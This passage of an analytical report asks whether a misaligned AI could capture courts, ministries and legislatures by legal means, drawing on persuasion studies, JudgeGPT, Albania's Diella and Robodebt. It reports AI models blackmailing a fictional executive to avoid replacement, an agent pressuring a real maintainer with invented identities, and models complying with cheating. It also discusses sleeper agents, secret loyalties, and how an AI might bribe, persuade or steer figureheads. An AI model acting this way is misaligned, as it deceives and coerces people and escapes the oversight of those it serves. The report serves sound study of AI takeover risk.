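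Proofreaders can miss a bad clause, especially when they are short-staffed. The department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since Trump returned to office, including more than 100 lawyers. But it would still have to publish its proposed rules and base them on reasoned decision-making, so outsiders could find the clause.

According to PYMNTS, two US judges acknowledged in 2025 that their staff had used AI to help draft court orders that contained errors. The judges were responsible for the orders, but that did not ensure that anyone had checked them properly.

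This does not mean that drafting held would-be autocrats back. Hungary's parliament put the judges' new retirement age into the constitution a week after a deputy proposed it, long before language models could write a statute. AI could help a small party draft as much legislation as Fidesz did, and opponents might struggle to read it all, but the party would still need the votes to pass it.

### How far judges follow advice

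An AI might influence decisions more through advice than through drafting, because an adviser sees a case before the official has made up his mind. In the largest experiment so far, described in *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly divided 1,559 trial judges in 118 courts in Pakistan into three groups. One got an AI assistant called JudgeGPT and training in how to use it, another got AI access and general training on technology and law, and the third got only the general training. Judges trained to use the assistant were more likely to adopt it and used it more.

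JudgeGPT paired OpenAI's GPT-4 with a collection of almost 130,000 court opinions and laws from Pakistan, and judges could use it to look up the law and write drafts of their rulings. Telkom University's *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026) reports that judges who had access and training resolved 6.3 percent more cases, and that their judgments did not become noticeably worse. According to The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs*, only about a quarter of the judges had used a language model before. Officials can therefore take up such a tool quickly when it saves them work.

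These results do not show that the judges deferred to JudgeGPT, since they may have used it to find precedents and save typing while deciding cases as they always had. To measure its influence on outcomes, researchers would have to give judges different advice in similar cases and compare the rulings.

Older tools are a better guide to how much officials defer to AI. Some courts give judges a computer-generated score that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime or miss a hearing. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on these tools, concludes that the effect of AI decision aids on pretrial and sentencing decisions is "modest or nonexistent". Either judges ignored the scores or the scores mostly matched their own judgment. But a busy judge may be more inclined to accept a finished draft than a score, because rejecting the draft means writing another one.

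Regular use of AI by judges is still limited in the United States. Northwestern University's *Federal judges report broad adoption of AI tools* (2026) reports that a team there sampled 502 active federal judges in December 2025 and received 112 replies. LawNext's *Survey finds majority of federal judges have used AI in their work* (2026) reports that most respondents had used AI for work but few did so daily. Those who used it in private life were more likely to use it at work. Fewer than a quarter of the sampled judges replied, and judges interested in AI may have been more likely to reply, so the survey may overstate its use.

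The greater danger is probably many judges using the same assistant. Montesinos had to bribe three Supreme Court judges for each case he wanted to win. An assistant with a hidden aim could tilt thousands of rulings slightly in one direction without making any single ruling look odd. There is no evidence that JudgeGPT did this.

### Experiments on persuasion

Researchers have measured persuasion much more carefully than the other tasks. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, covering 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position on a scale of 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models for about nine minutes, and then rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

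Models moved opinion by 8.3 points when told simply to be as persuasive as possible, and by 10.6 points when told to focus on facts and evidence. The researchers also trained a second model on earlier conversations to predict which reply would change a participant's mind most. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one that the second model rated highest. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, as much as one version of GPT-4o.

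Giving models people's initial views, and in some versions also their age and politics, made them only 0.4 points more persuasive on average. The most persuasive combination of methods would move opinion by an estimated 15.9 points, but almost 30 percent of the claims models made when using it were inaccurate.

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether people would act on what an AI told them. AI models urged participants to sign real petitions with their own names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, the conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The methods that changed opinions most differed from those that won the most signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who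 already did.

In June 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI with skilled human persuaders in a third set of experiments, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They analysed 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 people, who were not told whether their partner was human. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, prepared in advance and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. AI moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. Among participants who initially opposed a position, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent in the human groups.

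AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the models wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, the number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and AI did no better than debaters who had practised against it. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants were bad at telling them apart.

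In a separate experiment, canvassers and an AI asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence, compared with a conversation about something else.

Most of these effects faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The canvassers, debaters and other human persuaders had no detectable effect left. The researchers also detected no effect on a new donation decision after four and a half months.

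### Opinions and party discipline

A shift of a few points in public opinion can decide a close election, such as Peru's in 2026, when Keiko Fujimori won the presidency by a narrow margin. A campaign that could hold millions of conversations shortly before a vote might not care that the effect would fade later. But the participants in these experiments were paid to take part, while voters can ignore a message from a stranger. Rival campaigns can also use the same models.

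Getting people to sign petitions would help an AI less than the large effect suggests, because petitions work only if the institutions that receive them cooperate. Peru's opposition gathered more than a million signatures against Fujimori's third term, and Congress still blocked a referendum.

Capturing those institutions usually requires a group of legislators who repeatedly vote for the necessary changes. Fidesz won 133 seats in 2014, few enough that a single defection could have defeated a constitutional amendment if no other party supported it. Even if an AI could persuade each of 133 legislators with 99 percent reliability, and each decided independently, the chance that all of them would vote for an amendment would be 0.99 to the power of 133, or about 26 percent. The chance that five such amendments would all pass would be roughly one in 800.

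Real parties do much better than this because their members do not decide independently. A party leader can offer a safe seat or a ministry, or refuse to renominate a rebel. Members also have friends in the party and rivals outside it, and Peru's legislators had reason to fear prosecutors. These ties last for years, so no one has to win the argument again before each vote. An unfamiliar chatbot lacks such ties, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that AI's advantage over strangers may not extend to people whom an audience already knows and trusts.

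A long relationship with a legislator might help an AI persuade him. If he consulted the same assistant every day, he could hear its arguments hundreds of times, though nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations make the effects last. He would also have hundreds of chances to catch its false claims, some of which colleagues and journalists would correct. The experiments with strangers can't show whether the repetition or the scrutiny would matter more.

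### Choosing and paying people

Leaders who captured courts and armies often chose people they knew personally, such as Orbán's old friend Tünde Handó and Montesinos's classmates from the military academy. An AI has no old friends or classmates to choose from, but it could read everything a candidate for a court had written and try to predict how the candidate would rule. This may be useful where candidates have long public records.

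Past opinions are an imperfect guide to loyalty, however. In 2026, constitutional judges chosen by Fidesz let Tisza's amendment stand, even though some disliked it. An AI would need to predict how a judge would behave under pressure he had never faced, and the persuasion experiments did not test models on predictions that difficult.

They did not give models money to offer officials either. Montesinos could draw on state funds, but an AI would need its own source of money and a way to get it to people willing to take it. It would also need some hold over them afterwards, as Montesinos had with his tapes.

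### Threats

The evidence on threats is more worrying, although almost all of it comes from artificial situations. In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested 16 models from several developers and described the results in *Agentic misalignment*. Each model handled email at a fictional company, where it came across an executive's plan to replace it and damaging information about him. In the main version, the model's assigned goal also conflicted with the company's plans. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96 percent of trials. Most other models did so in more than half, but four did so in 15 percent or fewer.

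The researchers had set up the scenario so that blackmail looked like the only way for the model to achieve its goal. Models did not blackmail anyone when they faced neither replacement nor a conflict of goals. Anthropic knew of no such behaviour in real use, but it found that Claude misbehaved more often when it stated that the situation was real than when it stated that it was in a test. This is a reason not to dismiss the results as mere role-play.

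The tests measured whether a model would send a threat, but not whether the threat would work, because the executive was fictional. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported a case with a real target. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise in which agents, meaning AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had access to the internet. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused.

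AISI had switched off some safety filters, and in some runs a faulty instruction led the agent to believe that it could not finish the exercise by the intended route. It is unclear how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. AISI found no resulting harm, but warned that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being careful.

Officials might be easier to press than that maintainer, who had little to lose by saying no, but they might also be harder. Montesinos could make threats stick because he had the secret police, friendly judges and the armed forces behind him. An AI that has only a damaging secret has nothing left to threaten with once it reveals it. The official could also report the threat, and an open breach like that might unite the AI's opponents.

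### Who signs

In all of these cases, people still held the offices. A councillor proposed Porto Alegre's bill and a mayor signed it, and Pakistan's judges issued their own judgments. Other officials obey the person who holds an office rather than whoever wrote the order. An AI could try to rule through a figurehead, as long as the figurehead stayed loyal, but none of the experiments put a model in that position.

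In the table, "demonstrated" means people have used AI for the task in a real institution. "Not shown" means that none of these experiments and cases tested the task, so an AI may or may not be able to do it.

| Task | Status | Best evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding usable legal powers | Shown only in tests, and only in part | Strong answers to questions from real court hearings | An opening that the system found by itself |
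| Drafting laws and decisions | Demonstrated | Porto Alegre's ordinance | A harmful clause that reviewers missed |
| Advising officials | Demonstrated | Pakistani judges' use of JudgeGPT | Proof that the advice changed rulings |
| Choosing compliant appointees | Not shown | None | Any test of predicting loyalty |
| Persuading the public | Shown only in tests | Larger effects than elite debaters and canvassers | Lasting effects outside paid studies |
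| Persuading legislators | Not shown | None | Votes that a party's members cast together over years |
| Paying people | Not shown | None | Money, and a hold over those who take it |
| Threatening people | Shown only in tests | Blackmail of fictional executives; pressure on a real maintainer | A real person who gave in |
| Holding office | Not shown | None | Officials who accept an AI's orders as valid |

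## Institutions whose decisions are made by software

An AI would have less need for loyal officials in an institution that already let software make its decisions. Whoever controlled that software could change the decisions without persuading, paying or threatening the person who signed them. How much power this would give them depends on what the software does and who checks it.

### Advising, preparing and acting

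Some software only advises officials, such as the tools that produce risk scores for judges in some courts. Other software prepares a complete decision, such as a draft judgment or a refusal letter, for an official to sign. Software can also act alone, issuing a fine or stopping a payment before any official has seen the case.

Software whose output an official signs may differ little in practice from software that acts alone. An official who has to approve 200 files in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each, so he will probably accept most of the software's answers.

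If secretly altering the software's output would change an institution's decisions, and nobody would notice in time to reverse them, then whoever controls the software controls the institution in the matters the software handles.

Suppose an official properly checks one file in ten and spots half of the altered decisions in the files he checks. He catches 5 percent of all altered decisions. Someone who needed to alter only one decision would probably succeed, unless it was important enough to get much closer scrutiny. Someone who altered 1,000 would have about 50 caught, and the official might notice a pattern. A person who alters many decisions is therefore safe only if each one looks like an ordinary mistake or a reasonable judgment.

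Controlling the software gives no more power than the institution has. That power also depends on the police, the courts and other public bodies continuing to treat the institution's decisions as valid, since law, as Hart argued, rests on officials' practice.

### Why the law wants a person

Law mostly works by imposing duties on people. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) points out that even where the law recognises an artificial person, such as a company or a state, it regulates that entity through the humans who act for it. Parliament can question a human office-holder, a superior can dismiss him and a court can sometimes punish him. Knowing this gives him a reason to refuse an illegal order.

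The law can let software make decisions while a human still holds the office. Australian social security law lets the head of the responsible department use computer programs to make decisions, and treats each one as the department head's own. One person is then responsible for thousands of decisions they have never seen. Where the law requires an actual signature, software can still decide informally, because officials sign documents they have not read.

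### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI avatar called Diella as the minister for public procurement, which covers the contracts a state awards to private companies. According to Akin's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister*, Diella had started that January as a virtual assistant that helped people find documents on e-Albania, the government's online portal. Rama promised that public tenders would become "100% incorruptible".

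Legally, Diella was never a minister. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) explains that the constitution requires every cabinet member to be a natural person. The president's decree appointing the cabinet did not list Diella and made Rama responsible for "the establishment and functioning of the virtual minister". A human procurement minister could have disagreed with Rama or resigned. A month later, DW found no evidence that Diella made any decisions. Besmir Semanaj, an information technology specialist, called it "just a chatbot". The government had not disclosed Diella's code, its training data or who supervised it.

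Rama announced a second system, Gjoni, in November 2026 (Kokonozi, 2026, *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*). Gjoni is to handle a range of procurement processes while Diella oversees them. In his speech, which the government's Media and Information Agency published in *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Rama said Albania was now ready to start building the new electronic procurement system. The software that was supposed to clean up procurement therefore did not yet exist more than a year after Diella's appointment.

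Under the plan, AI will analyse risks and draft documents, and Diella will oversee the writing of technical specifications, the calculation of spending limits, and the examination and scoring of bids. Diella will also hold a virtual file on each business, drawn from more than 40 public registers. According to the government's summary, technology will support every step but people will still make the decisions.

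Rama has also promised that people will be able to check the process by hand. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* quotes him as saying that, contrary to early claims about the idea, the process "will not be closed off on Diella's screen". This is a better safeguard than an official's signature, because a company that has lost a contract has a strong reason to read every page. But the losing company can mainly check whether the winner's bid was scored correctly against the specification. Diella is to oversee the specifications too, and if one suits only a single company, a check of the scoring alone would miss it.

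Automation also transfers power from procurement officers to the people who build and maintain the software. 24 Orë's *“Diella”, ministrja virtuale kundër korrupsionit, u krijua nga një agjenci nën hetim* relays a report by OCCRP, a network of investigative journalists, that the agency that created Diella was under investigation over rigged tenders and links to a criminal group. An investigation does not establish guilt. Even so, software cannot be more trustworthy than the people who can change it, regardless of the Diella avatar's claim to have no personal interests.

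According to McCarthy Tétrault's *Albania makes history with AI cabinet member*, the Albanian government also planned to give 83 members of parliament their own AI assistants, and expected these to be working by the end of 2026. The assistants are meant to transcribe sessions, brief members on what they missed and suggest responses in debates. Albania also uses AI to translate its laws and bring them into line with EU law (Brojka, 2026, *AI in public Procurement*). If one model did all of this, a hidden aim in it could affect how laws were drafted, what legislators heard about them and who won public contracts.

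Other governments have similar ambitions. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a US official who told the *Washington Post* in February 2025 that "the end goal is replacing the human workforce with machines". The known uses of language models in government are more modest. Judges in Pakistan and the US Department of Transportation have used them to prepare decisions that people then issue, and even under Albania's plans, a person makes the final decision.

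### Robodebt

Much simpler software has already made unlawful decisions on a large scale. Australia's Robodebt scheme, piloted in 2015 and expanded in 2016, was meant to recover overpaid welfare benefits. A person's benefit depended on their earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office's records usually gave totals for much longer periods. The software spread the total evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the figures differed, the person had to prove the software wrong, sometimes with payslips that were years old, or the government would claim a debt.

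Suppose a man earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lost his job, and correctly reported no income while he claimed benefits in the second half. His income averaged A$1,000 a fortnight over the year's 26 fortnights, so the software would treat him as having hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when he earned nothing.

By law, benefits depended on actual earnings, so an average alone could not prove a debt. Government lawyers had warned about this in 2014, before the scheme started. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that debts calculated from averages had no legal basis. The department did not appeal, his rulings were not public, and the scheme carried on.

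Lawsuits stopped Australia's Robodebt scheme. Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, brought a case for Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the government had taken to pay a supposed debt. In November 2019 the government stopped raising debts based on averaged income alone, and the Federal Court declared Amato's debt invalid with the government's consent. By then the scheme had run for more than four years and had claimed money from more than 400,000 people. The government agreed in 2020 to refund A$721 million, and a royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme had been neither fair nor legal.

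Robodebt's software had no aims of its own, and ministers and senior officials chose to keep using it. The scheme is still worrying evidence about how institutions respond to automated decisions, because Australia had independent courts, a free press and competitive elections throughout. Many of the people affected were poor, and each received a separate letter suggesting they had made a mistake. Some staff objected, but the software could keep sending letters without their agreement.

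An AI that wanted to keep an unlawful rule in place could benefit from the same conditions. It would do worse against rich opponents, such as a construction company that lost a large Albanian contract and could hire lawyers the same week.

### Asking machines to cheat

Human staff can refuse to carry out a dishonest instruction. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested whether people ask machines to cheat for them, and whether machines are more likely than humans to comply.

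In the basic task, a participant privately saw ten rolls of a die and received one US cent for each point reported, so reporting a six every time earned the most. In the first study, researchers randomly assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or to delegate the reporting to a machine in one of three ways.

| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
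| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

A second study, of 801 people who could choose whether to delegate, found almost the same pattern among those who did. Köbis and colleagues' explanation is that people feel less guilty about cheating when their instructions are vague. Somebody who turns a dial towards profit can leave the method to the machine, and so avoid the plain knowledge of cheating that comes with writing "if the roll is 1, report 6". A minister who told a department's software to maximise debt recovery would have the same excuse.

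The third study compared machines with human agents. The researchers had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for both, and recruited another 975 people to carry them out. When people had to put the request into words, they did not clearly ask machines for more cheating than they asked of humans. Humans and machines overwhelmingly complied with instructions to be honest. When told to cheat fully, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98 percent of the time and Llama 3.3 did so 79 percent of the time. Human agents were much more likely to refuse and report the rolls honestly, although the researchers paid them to follow instructions.

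Warnings reduced cheating but usually did not eliminate it. The most effective warning told the model that it was not permitted to misreport die rolls under any circumstances, and came at the end of the user's instructions. General reminders about fairness and integrity worked less well. GPT-4, the oldest of the four models, responded to the warnings much more readily than the others. The researchers repeated the comparison with a task about under-reporting income for tax. According to PsyPost's *People are more likely to act dishonestly when delegating tasks to AI*, the models complied with dishonest requests less often in this task, but compliance was still their most common response without extra warnings.

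These models are now old, and misreporting a die roll for a few cents is much less serious than falsifying an election. A current model might well refuse such a request. The experiments are better evidence of what an institution loses when it replaces its staff with software. Some human employees refuse dishonest orders that nobody foresaw, whereas the most effective warning to the models had to name the specific act. A leader who wanted that act done would have no reason to include the warning.

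### Replacing the people who could refuse

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that even dictators need soldiers to use force, civil servants to run the state and workers to keep the economy going. This spreads power through society, because enough of these people can stop a ruler by refusing to cooperate. If AI systems could do all of their work and obeyed one person, he would no longer need these people's cooperation. He could ignore strikes, and could eventually replace even the allies who had helped him take power. In selectorate theory, this means that his winning coalition, the group whose support he needs to stay in power, could shrink to himself.

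A head of state could openly order that government and military AI systems put his commands first. Davidson and colleagues think the danger is greatest in the armed forces, where robots might replace soldiers. But loyal AI in civilian offices could also help him watch, censor and target his opponents, and the process could end in an executive coup. Much of this might be lawful, since governments can usually decide which software their departments use. However, everyone could see it happening, including the soldiers and officials about to lose their jobs.

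Secretly loyal AI systems would give no such warning, because they would appear to serve the public while advancing one person's interests. Davidson and colleagues think the heads of AI companies are the most likely source of such systems. A chief executive whose staff were mostly AI systems could tell them to build a secret loyalty into the next generation of models, which would then build it into the one after. Governments and armies might test these models, find nothing wrong, and buy them. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", experimental models that hide their real aims until they have a chance to act on them.

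The argument assumes AI that outperforms the best human experts in the relevant fields and can control robots able to replace soldiers and manual workers. It also assumes that governments would put such systems in charge of important work, which may take longer than developing them. Models have improved very quickly since Davidson and colleagues published their report in April 2025, but Albania took more than a year to go from announcing an AI minister to starting work on the procurement system.

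### Loyalty to the AI's own goals

A misaligned AI could not be openly loyal to itself in the same way, because no government would knowingly install such software. The AI would have to seem loyal to somebody else. Davidson and colleagues briefly mention that a leader might seize power with AI systems he believed were loyal to him, and hold it for a while before the systems took it from him.

The leader would then have used his legal authority, and perhaps his voters' support, to replace the staff who could have resisted the AI. Fujimori had some power over Montesinos, who needed him in office. A leader whose officials and soldiers were all AI systems might have no such power over them, and he would become a figurehead as soon as they stopped obeying him.

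Goals that an AI acquired by accident during training would also be harder to investigate than a secret loyalty to a chief executive. A secret loyalty has a human beneficiary, who must arrange it and might confess, boast or leave records. With accidental goals, there might be no human accomplice to catch. But a misaligned AI would lack a powerful sponsor to weaken the tests or protect it from an inquiry.

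Some of the remedies that Davidson and colleagues propose would work better against people who use AI to seize power than against an AI that seizes power itself. A rule that no single person may direct enough military AI for a coup limits ambitious leaders but does little about an AI that ignores its instructions. Audits for hidden loyalties could help with both problems, as could buying critical systems from several independent suppliers. Copies of one model probably share its goals, including any it acquired by accident, but another company's model may not have them.

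### AI that refuses unlawful orders

O'Keefe and colleagues worry about a government staffed by "AI henchmen", which would be loyal to their superiors and indifferent to the law. They propose instead to build "law-following AI", which serves its user but refuses to do anything illegal on the user's behalf. They would require this by law in high-stakes settings such as government, where officials often have immunity and lawsuits are a weak deterrent.

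Under the proposal for law-following AI, the law would impose duties directly on AI agents without giving them the rights of a person. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, identifies this legal status as the proposal's central innovation. Developers would also have to design agents that rigorously obey a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. They would not have to translate every statute into code, because current models can read legal texts and reason about them with some reliability. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (2025), O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan add that governments should verify that an agent obeys the law before giving it any power. Law-following AI remains a research programme, and the *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) call it "plausibly desirable".

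Law-following AI would stop some of the steps that human leaders took, but not others.

| Step | Would the AI refuse? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Montesinos's bribes | Yes | Bribery was a crime |
| Announcing a false result in Venezuela in 2024 | Yes | Election law required the council to publish the real one |
| Robodebt's averaging | Probably | The law required actual earnings |
| Retiring Hungary's judges at 62 | Unclear | The new constitution supported it, but an EU court later found that it broke EU law |
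| Treating the Venezuelan Assembly's laws as void in 2016 | Unclear | The Supreme Tribunal ordered it, probably unlawfully |
| Adding judges to Hungary's Constitutional Court | No | Parliament had the required two thirds |
| Hungary's winner compensation | No | Parliament passed it as an ordinary part of election law |

The proposal would have helped most in Venezuela, where the government relied heavily on breaking the law or not applying it. Maduro could not have kept the presidency in 2024 if the officials who saw the national totals had insisted on publishing them. The proposal would have helped much less in Hungary, where Fidesz could usually change the law first.

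The unclear cases are the hardest to fix. An agent that follows the law needs somebody to settle what the law is, normally the highest court. If a leader has captured the court, an agent that accepts its rulings will carry out the leader's wishes. If the agent rejects them, it is relying on its own reading of the constitution, and a misaligned AI could use the same freedom to disobey any ruling it disliked.

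Strict obedience could even speed up lawful capture. Human officials sometimes delay, leak, resign or complain in public, as Baka did when he criticised the plans for Hungary's courts, but an agent that refused only illegal orders would process a valid dismissal immediately. A misaligned AI could also pursue its goals legally through appointments, procurement and rules, as long as it could get people or institutions to adopt them.

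Davidson and colleagues would add a rule that government AI must not serve partisan interests. This rule would cover some lawful steps, but somebody would have to decide which measures are partisan, and the experts disagreed about that in Hungary in 2026. An AI told to protect entrenched officials from a new majority might have refused to process Sulyok's removal, preserving what Fidesz had built. One told to undo capture might have helped Tisza choose all six new constitutional judges alone. In either case, the people who wrote the AI's instructions would have settled a constitutional dispute in place of the parliament Hungarians had elected to settle it.

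## Whether an AI would still need human supporters

Orbán, Chávez and Fujimori all won elections before they captured anything. A misaligned AI would start with no voters and no allies, which is the main reason to doubt that it could follow their methods. The argument runs as follows:

1. Every known legal capture rested on a coalition of people who gained from it.
2. An AI cannot stand for election or hold public office.
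3. An AI would therefore have to borrow somebody else's coalition, buy one, deceive people into acting as one, or replace them with machines.
4. Each of these can fail.

The conclusion is weaker than it seems, because the human leaders' methods could fail too. The more important questions are how each method would fail and whether an AI could do anything about it.

### Who has to gain

The claim that leaders need a coalition to capture a state holds for Hungary, Venezuela and Peru. But everyone who has captured a state was human, so these cases show only what human leaders needed. Many of the people who helped them gained nothing by it. The clerks who processed the Hungarian judges' retirements earned the same salary either way, and Tamás Sulyok signed the amendment that ended his own presidency.

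People can be led to support a coup by the expectation that it will succeed, even if they are offered little reward. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson describes Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that officers in a military coup mostly want to be on the winning side. A plotter therefore has to convince each officer that the others have already accepted the new government. Davidson thinks a tenth of an army could be enough to carry out a coup even if the rest preferred the old government, as long as they did not know how many of their colleagues agreed.

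Officials who apply a new law are in a similar position, since each expects the others to apply it. An AI would thus need many people to obey, but far fewer of them would have to gain from obeying. It would still need some who gained, because somebody has to take the first risky step, and the legislators who changed sides for Montesinos wanted money or favours in return.

### Ruling without holding office

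The law bars AIs from holding office, as the case of Diella in Albania shows, and a parliament would need the votes to lift that bar. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a legal form called the "A-corp" for AI agents, relies on this kind of limit to answer the fear that AI will slowly take power from people. It argues that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

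Peruvians kept the vote throughout the years when Vladimiro Montesinos, an unelected presidential adviser, held power, so the vote alone is not a reliable safeguard. Lacking an office would hurt an AI mainly when its allies turned against it, because a minister who broke with it could still sign orders, while the AI would have to find another minister to sign them.

### When a figurehead can defect

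An AI could most easily use the coalition of a leader or party that already relies on it. The leader would provide votes and legal authority in exchange for the AI's advice, drafting and persuasion. But the leader would have a reason to break with the AI once he or she would do better without it.

Suppose a politician has a 50 percent chance of keeping office without the AI and an 80 percent chance with it, but must let the AI make some of the decisions he cares about. If the value of office to him falls in proportion to the share of decisions he gives up, he does better with the AI as long as he keeps more than 62.5 percent of them (0.5/0.8) and gives up less than 37.5 percent.

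If the partnership succeeds, and loyal judges and election officials raise his chance without the AI to 75 percent, he will give up only about 6 percent of the decisions. Capturing institutions staffed by people makes the AI less useful to him, because the new judges owe their posts to him and may not know that the AI was involved.

Automated institutions would have the opposite effect. If the courts and ministries ran on the AI's software and leaving it would cut his chance to 10 percent, he would accept losing up to 87.5 percent of the decisions. An AI that wanted a dependable figurehead would therefore have more reason to install its software in government offices than to fill them with his friends.

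A leader who depends on an AI needs to keep its support only if he cannot get the same help elsewhere. Several companies sell capable models, so he could replace one AI with another, much as Montesinos could replace an expensive legislator with a cheaper one. In winning-coalition theory, the AI might itself be an easily replaced supporter.

The AI could also keep evidence that the leader had let it govern for him. Montesinos's tapes gave him this kind of hold over Fujimori. An AI's threat might be weaker, because the leader could say that he had taken bad advice from a faulty product and had since got rid of it, while evidence of bribery would be harder to explain away.

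Controlling only the leader may not be enough. Peru's parties dropped Dina Boluarte when she became a burden, and Venezuela's judges and generals accepted Delcy Rodríguez as soon as Maduro was gone. An AI that had won over only the leader would lose its influence when that leader fell, while one that advised the whole party might keep it.

### What an AI can promise

An AI without voters might try to buy help. Much of what a patron offers has to come later, as Montesinos's monthly instalments did. An official who accepts such an offer must believe that the patron will still exist and be able and willing to pay.

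Suppose an AI promises to pay a judge every month of a nine-year term, 108 payments in all. If there is a 5 percent chance each month that somebody switches the AI off, retrains it or finds its money, and the payments then stop for good, the judge would receive only about 19 payments on average. If the monthly risk were 20 percent, the average would be about four.

Those rates are invented, but companies do retire commercial models quickly. Wu (2026) calculates in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that OpenAI's GPT-4o was available in ChatGPT for 641 days before the company retired it. A nine-year judicial term is about five times as long. Officials can judge a president's chances of staying in power from polls and the election calendar, but a company can retire a model with a few weeks' notice.

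A successor model might honour the promise if it had the same goals. The official would have no good way to check whether it did, since training can change a model's goals and a model can hide them. He could question a copy of the AI thousands of times before accepting its offer, which nobody can do with a human patron. But a model like the experimental sleeper agents could give reassuring answers every time.

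An AI could avoid some of these problems by paying in advance, though it would then lose its leverage over the official. It could also leave money with a third party to release on a fixed date, or act through a company. If the law let AI agents run companies that could own property and be sued, people could enforce an AI's promises against the company even after the AI was gone.

But courts would not enforce a bribe, so such a company would be more useful for offering lawful rewards, such as a well-paid job after an official leaves office or an advertising contract for a friendly newspaper. Hungary's state advertising shows that such rewards can be very effective.

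If an AI promises to pay people later, it also gives everyone still waiting for the money a reason to oppose switching it off.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

Some people have already campaigned, unpaid, against the withdrawal of a model. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it introduced GPT-5. Users protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days the company restored the model for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some of these subscribers had needed more time to move their work and preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

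OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. A petition to keep it had more than 13,000 signatures by early February, according to PiunikaWeb (2026), but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision.

The protesters had mixed motives. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English posts made by just 381 accounts in the first nine days. About 27 percent of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13 percent described depending on it for work. Losing the choice of model seems to have turned private grief into a protest about users' rights, although Lai cautions that the data show only an association.

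Wu collected 61,846 posts by 6,270 accounts from August 2025 to March 2026. In 46 percent of the posts that made a clear demand, users wanted OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, and in 42 percent they wanted continued access to GPT-4o. These percentages are provisional because a language model sorted the posts and Wu had not finished checking its reliability.

Political support ranges from voting for someone to carrying out their orders. None of Wu's ten categories of demand concerns who should hold public office. The numbers were also tiny compared with those for the petition against Fujimori's third term, which still failed.

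The campaign is more worrying as an obstacle to withdrawing a model. A small group of paying customers made OpenAI reverse a major product decision within days. Wu reports that a member of OpenAI's technical staff later publicly described the model, GPT-4o, as "insufficiently aligned". *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) relays one researcher's warning that a model trained to respond to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. A model could have this effect without aiming to survive. If a misaligned AI inspired the same loyalty, its developer might hesitate for a few weeks before withdrawing it, which would benefit the AI even if nobody had voted for it.

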